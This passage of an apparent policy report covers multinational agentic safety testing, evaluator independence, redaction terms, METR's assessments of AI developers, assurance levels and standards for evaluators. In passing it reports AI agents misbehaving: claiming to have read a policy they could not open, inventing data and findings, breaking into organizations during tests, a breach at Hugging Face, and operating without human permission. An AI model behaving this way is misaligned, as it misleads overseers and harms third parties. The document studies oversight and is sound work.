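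*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two models tested passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because they count dangerous behavior and mere incompetence alike as failures. On the tasks with a trap, an agent failed if it did something dangerous, but also if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks.

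Tools made translation harder because the task and the software had to match. If a translator changed a person's name in the instructions but not in the tool, the agent might not find that person. In many cases, unrealistic tools also revealed that the task was a test, but some agents seemed to suspect a simulation even when the tools didn't reveal it. One invented personal data for a fake Social Security application while describing the task as an exercise about a fictional character.

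Two AI models graded the agents, and they disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually too lenient, and they disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Anyone using an AI grader in several languages should check it against native speakers of each language, because a grader that agrees with people in English may not do so in other languages.

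Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two other models. They changed one setting at a time to see what mattered:

- Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. This may not apply to more capable models, since UK AISI later found large gains from raising the budget to 100 million.
- On one benchmark, each model solved about half of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off.
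- The models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability.

Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when they made its output more random, while Model F was barely affected. In UK AISI's summary, Model F did worse and Model E was barely affected. Because the Network didn't name the models, outsiders can't repeat the test to find out which account is right.

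### One set of scenarios, two test set-ups

South Korea and Singapore have since run a joint exercise of their own on whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, such as handling refunds or setting up a new employee's accounts. They agreed on 11 scenarios, and each institute ran them ten times on three models using its own software. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the results of the 660 runs:

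| Model | Fully safe in Singapore's runs | Fully safe in Korea's runs | Fully safe and correct in Singapore's runs | Fully safe and correct in Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the agents. A buyer can put some trust in the ranking, but shouldn't assume that Model A would be safe 57% of the time in the buyer's own office.

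The institutes also tracked how often a safety check never came into play. In Korea's runs, this was true of 82% of the checks on Model C, because the model usually failed before it could leak anything. If an agent avoids emailing the wrong person only because it can't send email at all, evaluators shouldn't count that as safe behavior.

Agents sometimes treated a step as complete when it wasn't. One agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy but claimed to have read it, and followed a policy it had made up.

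To make grading more reliable, the institutes replaced broad questions with specific ones, such as whether an email disclosed any API keys. In a sample of the January results, people still disagreed with the AI grader 18% of the time on safety, but only 6% to 7% of the time on whether the agent did the task correctly. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report from June, covered 12 tasks and found that no agent was fully correct and safe across all of them.

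### Who designs the tests and who can run them

A November 2026 study by Adan and colleagues examines how much control each participant has in projects like these. It distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide which harms to test for and which tasks and scoring rules to use. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run the test.

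In the July 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote ten of the fraud tasks, or about one in eight, on topics including phishing and impersonation. They also translated the test into Kiswahili and graded the results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and scored them under its own framework. Kenya had some say over the content of the test but no documented way to run it again.

The researchers compiled 29 records, one for each institute in each of the Network's three exercises:

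| Member | Exercises with a documented role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| European Union, France, South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Canada is rich, so national income alone doesn't explain the pattern.

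Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African participants had little or no independence where outsiders controlled both the design and the resources. The researchers rated several teams partly independent because these teams designed their own tests but relied on resources that others could withdraw. AfroBench, for example, tests models in 64 African languages using temporary credits from Google and OpenAI.

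Only two projects got a high rating. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of grant-funded computing on high-end chips. A South African team analyzed the sentiment of tweets using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Both projects were small, which suggests that independence doesn't always require a large budget.

Lack of hardware isn't always the obstacle either. In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to test an AI model, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis, using a single consumer-grade graphics card. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the African sites, which free computing credits wouldn't fix.

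The study's evidence has several weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- Twelve projects are too few for statistical conclusions, and two of them are Kenya's roles in the Network's exercises, so the two sets of evidence overlap.
- Seven of the 29 records are nearly empty, because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three lead institutes.
- The researchers relied on public documents, which can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Either may have agreed to specialize in languages.
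- They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The link between independence and control of resources is therefore partly true by definition.

They also point out that AI graders were least reliable in the languages of participants with little control over the July 2025 exercise. The earlier multilingual exercise doesn't fit this pattern. Its AI grader did worst in Japanese, although Japan was a co-lead, and disagreed with people no more than 5% of the time in Kiswahili. A better explanation may be that developers have little data for training models in some languages.

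### Sharing control without losing comparability

In joint testing, a member that translates and grades one language sees results in eight or nine others, which it would struggle to produce alone. Shared prompts and software save work, and native speakers catch mistakes that an AI grader misses. A country doesn't need a large institute to take part. Australia drew on researchers from a national science agency, a university and private groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

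But a member that only translates and grades can't check the lead's settings or retest a model after an update. It may also be unable to investigate a risk that matters mostly in its own country. This is less of a problem when the materials are public. The February 2025 prompts are online and both models were open-weight, so any member with enough computing power could repeat that test. Repeating the July 2025 tests on fraud and leaks would be harder, because one of the agents was a closed model.

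Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and computing power, on written terms that last several years. Each participant would also lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring, and could publish separately and keep using the tools afterward. They want governments and international bodies to fund permanent evaluation teams in Africa, because temporary projects can't keep testing new models as they come out.

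Direct access is the stronger of the two main proposals. It would make the arrangement fairer and the results more accurate, since the pilot's scoring problem came to light only because three institutes had run the same test. Letting all ten members lead a part could produce ten scoring systems and results that nobody could compare, which would defeat much of the purpose of testing together.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one common set of tasks and scoring rules for the main comparison and let each member add tests for risks it considers important. Members could also rerun the common test in languages spoken in their countries. Australia did this in Mandarin Chinese in February 2025, and Japan did it in Japanese. Kenya could do the same in Kiswahili if the lead institute shared its code and the Network paid for the computing.

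## Publishing results and judging how much confidence they support

An evaluator can find a serious problem and still have no right to tell anyone outside the developer. The contract agreed before the work starts usually determines whether the developer has to approve the report, what the developer can remove, how long it can delay publication, and whether the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing.

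### The terms that decide what the public learns

A developer with a right of approval can stop publication. METR did its earliest tests, of GPT-4 and Claude, under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to think of that work as auditing. An approval right can influence a report even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator who expects an objection may soften the text.

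A redaction right lets the developer remove specific information. Its effect depends on how broadly the contract defines that information. Hardly anyone would object to removing instructions for making a weapon, but a right to remove any nonpublic information covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten safeguards and finds that eight work and two fail. The developer removes the two failures from the report, arguing that the details would help attackers. Every remaining sentence is true, but readers will think that all the safeguards work. The evaluator could correct this impression without helping attackers, but only if its contract allows it to state that the report omits findings that would make readers more worried.

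Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. That way, someone who can act on the findings sees all of them. A regulator is probably the most useful recipient, since a board may share the executives' reasons for keeping quiet.

Delaying publication is sometimes justified, for example when a developer needs time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it. But a report on a new model is much less useful to a customer who has already signed a contract to use it. A sensible agreement sets a maximum delay, after which the evaluator can publish whatever is safe to publish.

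### METR's approach to transparency

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. METR applied similar principles in its assessment of Anthropic, published three weeks later. Its agreement let it do three things:

- publish its overall conclusions about risk
- disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact
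- state whether the findings depended to a significant extent on what Anthropic had removed

METR puts this information in a "redaction summary statement" at the top of a report. METR distinguishes this kind of openness from transparency about the evidence itself, which would let outsiders draw their own conclusions from it.

When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. In a similar review the following March, METR (2026) assessed redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality. Materiality matters most to a reader, because a conclusion may depend entirely on one redacted number yet be unaffected by the removal of ten pages of technical detail.

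A redaction statement still depends on the evaluator's judgment of what is important. For example, METR's report on four developers in early 2026 included a statement that nothing important was missing except where noted. METR acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. It hadn't considered these details important enough to mention individually, but a reader with different concerns might have.

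### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the development of more capable AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

The work lasted about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists what Anthropic shared with METR: data on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for future ones, and Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration. METR also interviewed the staff responsible for this work and used informal polls of employees.

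METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. That range is wide enough to affect planning, since a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about nine months at the low end and four months at the high end.

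The report also gives a narrower range for the growth of an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' benchmark scores. The index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This interval covers statistical uncertainty in the index, while METR's wider range also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor guide to what the models can do.

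METR gave several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speedup. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the speedup is 1.9 times, but measured against a more normal earlier rate of 12 points, it is about 1.6 times. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

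The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and it thought AI assistance probably accounted for much of the speedup. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is compatible with an overall speedup of about two. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of the work and no faster at the other half, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast.

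The employees' figure still warrants caution. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for relying on a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Some of these criticisms may also apply to informal polls, and METR acknowledged in November that the staff reports were hard to interpret.

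Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that there was disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team about how to read the evidence. The estimate of a doubling was the view of most of the staff who worked on the project. METR deserves credit for telling readers this, because a single number would have suggested more agreement than there was.

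### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from the assessment, a much broader right than it has under its later agreement with METR's embedded evaluators. It couldn't block METR's overall conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR listed the important evidence in a table, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence could support several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. It concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

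Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He made the same argument Anthropic gave the British parliamentary committee, that the missing details could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", and added that this would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but was still weighing the pros and cons.

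The roadmap argument is a good one. If Anthropic has found a much faster way to improve its models, publishing the method could speed up every developer. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary for safety. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing more by showing the unredacted report to a second evaluator or a government institute, which could then state whether it agreed with METR.

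That day METR also published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said there that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The interviews and surveys in METR's assessment suggested that AI was doubling the pace of progress. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because METR's data ran into October and included a model that finished training after the August report came out.

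Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. This was her own reading of the policy and of her colleagues' report. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

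### What a reader can conclude from the assessment

METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR doesn't take payment from Anthropic, had deep access for 11 weeks, and reached a conclusion less comfortable for the company than its own published account. The confidence interval for the index's speedup has a lower bound of 1.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change.

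Access to unreleased models mattered because the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the company's public models could argue that it had.

The evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling, and the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than both. Outsiders can't check how METR ruled out other causes, and the index isn't an independent measurement because Anthropic built it for its own models.

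The report is even weaker evidence about the future. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it got more detailed information, so it wasn't confident in the result. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public report doesn't include enough information to settle whether a shortage of computing power will soon slow progress.

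The assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether other developers are accelerating at the same rate. It also doesn't establish that the acceleration will cause harm, which depends on the models' behavior and the company's safeguards. METR studies those separately.

### Two other METR reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside four companies would start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's review of the Hugging Face breach examined one incident at OpenAI. The table compares how METR produced these two reports and the assessment of Anthropic.

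| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face review | Assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Period of work in 2026 | February 16 to March 16 | Six days on site between July 29 and August 16 | August 12 to October 29 |
| Main evidence | Tests of internal models; company information on how staff used and monitored AI | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board records and conversations with nine researchers | Internal research data, interviews and polls |
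| Developer's rights | Remove or anonymize its nonpublic information; withdraw without public notice | Remove nonpublic information | Remove nonpublic information |
| Missing evidence, according to METR | Nothing else important, beyond what the report notes | Nothing else important, beyond what the report notes | Most of the evidence it found most informative |
| Time from end of work to publication | About nine weeks | Ten days | One week |

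The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report couldn't veto METR's public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which nonpublic information METR could use. METR sent all four a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The weakest term let a company leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, without METR telling the public. So readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report. A better agreement would let a company withdraw but require METR to name it.

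METR also explained how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the work. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. These concessions may be reasonable for getting four competitors to take part in a first attempt. But a customer who wants to know which company is safest can't infer anything from the lack of comparisons.

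In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the benchmark contributed to the behavior. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem, so it can't provide assurance that a similar breach won't happen again. METR has said that a full investigation, which would also look for the cause in the model's training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

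The extra visits greatly improved the review. OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators said the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, which led them to substantially revise their report. They also drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, but that the set captured only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. METR therefore didn't have to rely on OpenAI's assurance about how complete the set was.

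The AI agents that did most of the reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the breach, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. Anyone repeating this kind of work should have a model from a different developer, or more people, reread a random sample.

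OpenAI also let METR publish only 30 of the more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

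### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. Each higher level requires the auditor to take less on trust from the company.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible as of January 2026? | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; the conclusions mostly concern a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
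| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more nonpublic information and considers risks across the company | Not yet standard, but a near-term goal | The most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Much less, but the auditor still can't fully rule out serious deception | No | Research and early trials |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company hide a serious deception | No | Research and later trials |

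Suppose a company claims that it monitors all the AI agents it uses internally. An auditor at a low assurance level might accept the company's list of agents and check that each one is monitored. An auditor at AAL-4 would have to detect whether the company had deliberately left some agents off the list. That could require an independent way to account for what the company's computers are doing, which is much harder than reading documents or testing a model.

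None of METR's three reports is a full audit of a company, and METR didn't give them AALs. But it's possible to estimate where they would fall:

- The Hugging Face review would probably be AAL-1. It included strong checks on some of the raw data, but it covered one incident and left out the company's safeguards and response.
- The *Frontier Risk Report* would also be AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. METR looked at how whole companies used AI internally, but it depended on them for much of its information about monitoring.
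- The assessment of Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because METR had deep access to internal data and staff. It falls short of the full standard because it addressed only one kind of risk and relied heavily on data that Anthropic had compiled.

The levels measure how much the auditor has to trust the company, but readers also have to trust the auditor. In the assessment of Anthropic, METR could check much more than usual, but the public could check much less than METR. A high AAL would therefore be only part of the reason to believe a heavily redacted report. The auditor's independence and track record would also matter a lot, as would a second opinion from someone who had seen the same evidence.

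Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid, and that they expire when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a report on a monitoring system could expire when the company replaces the model that does the monitoring. Without such a rule, a company can keep citing a favorable report long after changing the system it describes.

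The AAL proposal isn't independent of the organizations it would grade. Its many authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These evaluators have good reason to want audits that go deeper than current practice, because such audits would create more work for them, but they also know from experience what auditors can and can't check.

### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

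*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for reporting on an evaluation, covering matters such as the evaluator's background, the scope, the methods, access and how the evaluator communicates the results. It also asks evaluators to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. Canada's government makes a similar case for common principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, since developers, governments and independent researchers currently disclose different things. Until evaluators use a common format, a reader can ask these questions:

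- Could the developer have stopped publication? If so, a favorable report is weaker evidence, because an unfavorable one might never have appeared.
- What could the developer remove, and does the evaluator state whether the removed material affected the conclusions? If there is no such statement, ask whether the contract allowed one.
- Who chose the questions, the dates and the data? Look for the most worrying question that the evaluator didn't answer, and find out whether the developer had ruled it out of scope.
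- Which facts did the evaluator check, and which did it accept from the developer? A random sample drawn by the evaluator is better evidence than a set of examples chosen by the company.
- Did people or AI agents read the raw material? If agents did, ask how much of their work people checked and who made the model they ran on.
- Does the uncertainty range cover only statistical error, or also the chance that the test measures the wrong thing?
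- Did the evaluator's staff disagree, and did concern for its relationship with the developer affect the text?
- When did the evidence end, and what has the developer changed since then? If the company has replaced the model or its safeguards, ask the evaluator which conclusions still apply.
- Has anyone else seen the unredacted evidence? If a decision depends heavily on the report, ask the developer to let a second evaluator read it and publish whether it agrees.

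## Standards and accreditation for evaluators

Most people who rely on an evaluation don't have time to investigate the evaluator. In other industries they rarely need to, because someone has already checked that the laboratory or inspector is competent. A similar system is beginning to form for AI, but so far it mostly covers how companies manage AI rather than how well evaluators test models.

### The accreditation chain

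For example, a standards body publishes safety requirements for electric kettles, such as how hot the handle may get. A laboratory tests a kettle against them. An accreditation body checks the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and can withdraw its accreditation if the work is poor. Governments recognize the accreditation body, so officials can accept the laboratory's report without repeating the test. The EU sets its requirements for accreditation in a 2008 regulation, and in February 2026 the European Commission updated the list of standards that support the regulation.

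For AI, the starting point is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organization develops or uses AI. A certification body audits organizations and certifies those that meet the requirements.

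Certification bodies have their own standards to meet. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. ISO (2025) published the latter in July 2025 for certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them. Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, staff competence, follow-up audits, complaints and the withdrawal of certificates. Two annexes on how much time an audit should take fill 14 of its 31 numbered pages. A minimum audit time makes it harder for a certifier to win customers by offering a cheap, hurried audit.

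Anthropic's certificate, which the company announced in January 2025, shows who does what:

| Role | Kettle | Anthropic's AI management system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the requirements | Electrical safety standard | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Checks that the product or company meets them | Testing laboratory | Schellman, a certification company |
| Checks the checker | National accreditation body | ANSI National Accreditation Board |
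| Accepts the accreditation | Governments | Accreditation bodies abroad, through an international agreement |

Schellman issued the certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. A buyer looking at a certificate that old should ask whether the certifier has since shown that it meets the standard.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out

Suppose a developer requires its staff to test every new model for dangerous biological advice. An auditor can confirm that the tests took place, that a manager signed off the results and that someone followed up on the problems. But the resulting certificate doesn't show whether the tests were any good, and it doesn't set a limit on how often the model may give dangerous advice. In principle, two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's chatbot gave harmful medical advice ten times as often as the other's.

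In July 2026, 18 months after announcing its certificate, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Schellman's job was to audit the company's management system, not to predict how a model would behave with internet access, so the break-ins don't show that it made a mistake. A certificate is still useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier keeps records and has someone responsible for handling incidents, but it is very weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

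ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for test laboratories, is closer to what AI evaluators need. It requires a laboratory to use suitable methods, estimate the uncertainty in its results and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' results. The government institutes' November 2024 pilot, which exposed a scoring problem in Singapore's set-up, was one such comparison. But a laboratory gets accreditation for particular kinds of test, and AI has few tests that experts agree on. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

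### Who writes the standards

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. National standards bodies send experts, comment on drafts and vote on the result. A final draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

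Standards for evaluators take time to develop. In 2024 NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, listed ISO/IEC 42006 as a committee draft. ISO published the standard more than a year later.

In Europe, two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. The European Commission asked them in 2023 for standards to support the EU's AI Act, and revised the request in 2025. These standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. Unlike ordinary ISO standards, they can have legal force. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the company meets the matching legal requirement unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

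The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as a standard for meeting Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires a quality management system. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said one reason was that the Act has a fundamentally different concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which includes risks to the organization's own goals, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company therefore can't rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that it complies with Article 17.

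JTC 21 instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission's decision to list it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first AI Act standard to be listed, more than three years after the Commission's original request.

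CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard's presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the EU AI Act. A company still needs other evidence that its system is accurate, robust and secure. EN 18286 is also another standard for management processes, so an auditor who checks a company against it will learn more about the company's procedures than about its model.

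### Delays and attempts to go faster

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline in fall 2025 and set a new target of the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the wider working groups for comment. Each draft would still go out for public consultation, but CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual final vote if the response was positive.

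Skipping the vote on a standard leaves any comments from the consultation for the next version, so a mistake that a reviewer finds could still be published. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

Lawmakers also gave the committee more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and policing, and from August 2, 2028, for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

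NIST has tried to speed up agreement on a first draft, which is often the slowest part of writing a standard. In March 2025 it began a pilot of "zero drafts", in which NIST staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary text and hand it to a standards organization, whose members can change it through their usual process. The early topics included documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI. Starting from a complete text should save a committee months, but it doesn't remove the later rounds of comments and votes. Writing the first draft also gives NIST a good deal of influence, since people who join later tend to edit that draft instead of starting again.

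### Who sits on the European committee

It is hard to find out who writes the European standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not whom the expert works for. The code of conduct also prohibits participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

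The best available figures come from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group sent in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the claim of industry dominance, but "independents" is a vague category. For example, if 55 of 100 experts were in these groups but 15 of those were consultants with industry clients, only 40 would be independent of industry. A head count also doesn't show who has time to attend every meeting and write the text.

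The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs technical experts and companies will be the main users. It also points out that other groups hold positions on the committee. An association for small businesses leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these three organizations and an environmental coalition a total of about €4.2 million a year to cover their standards work on all subjects, not just AI.

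The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman case record, 2026). But she asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request seems right, because rules that hide who is writing a text with legal effects are bad rules, even if the Commission followed them. Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would take little effort and would settle much of the argument.

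### Whether to standardize now

The main advantage of formal standards is that no single company or government controls them. A method that dozens of national bodies have approved is harder to dismiss as one evaluator's opinion than a guide from OpenAI or METR. Formal standards also fit into existing law. Courts, customs officials and insurers already know what to do with an accredited certificate, but they would have to work out what a METR report means.

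The slow pace is a serious problem for AI in particular. GPT-4 was new when the Commission made its first request in 2023. By the time the Commission listed the first standard, models were breaking into companies during tests. A standard for secure testing written in 2024 could easily have left out the real-time monitoring that UK AISI began adding after its July 2026 incident.

The science of AI measurement may also be too immature for standards. When the Commission reviews a draft standard, it checks whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording allows arbitrary choices. It would be hard for many AI tests to pass. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for instance, depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. A standards committee could require everyone to use the same method, but that method could still be wrong. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission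 officials reviewed all the European drafts and objected to their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and to how the standards fitted together.

Formal standards can start now with the parts of an evaluation that are unlikely to change. Whatever the next model can do, an evaluator will need to keep logs, report uncertainty, disclose conflicts of interest and protect a developer's secrets. Advice on which benchmark to use, or how to stop a model from cheating, is better left to guides like the International Network's, which its members can revise in months.

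### Britain's roadmap and Singapore's pilots

In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying individual evaluators, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It preferred to start with individuals because methods and firms are hard to certify before experts agree on standards.

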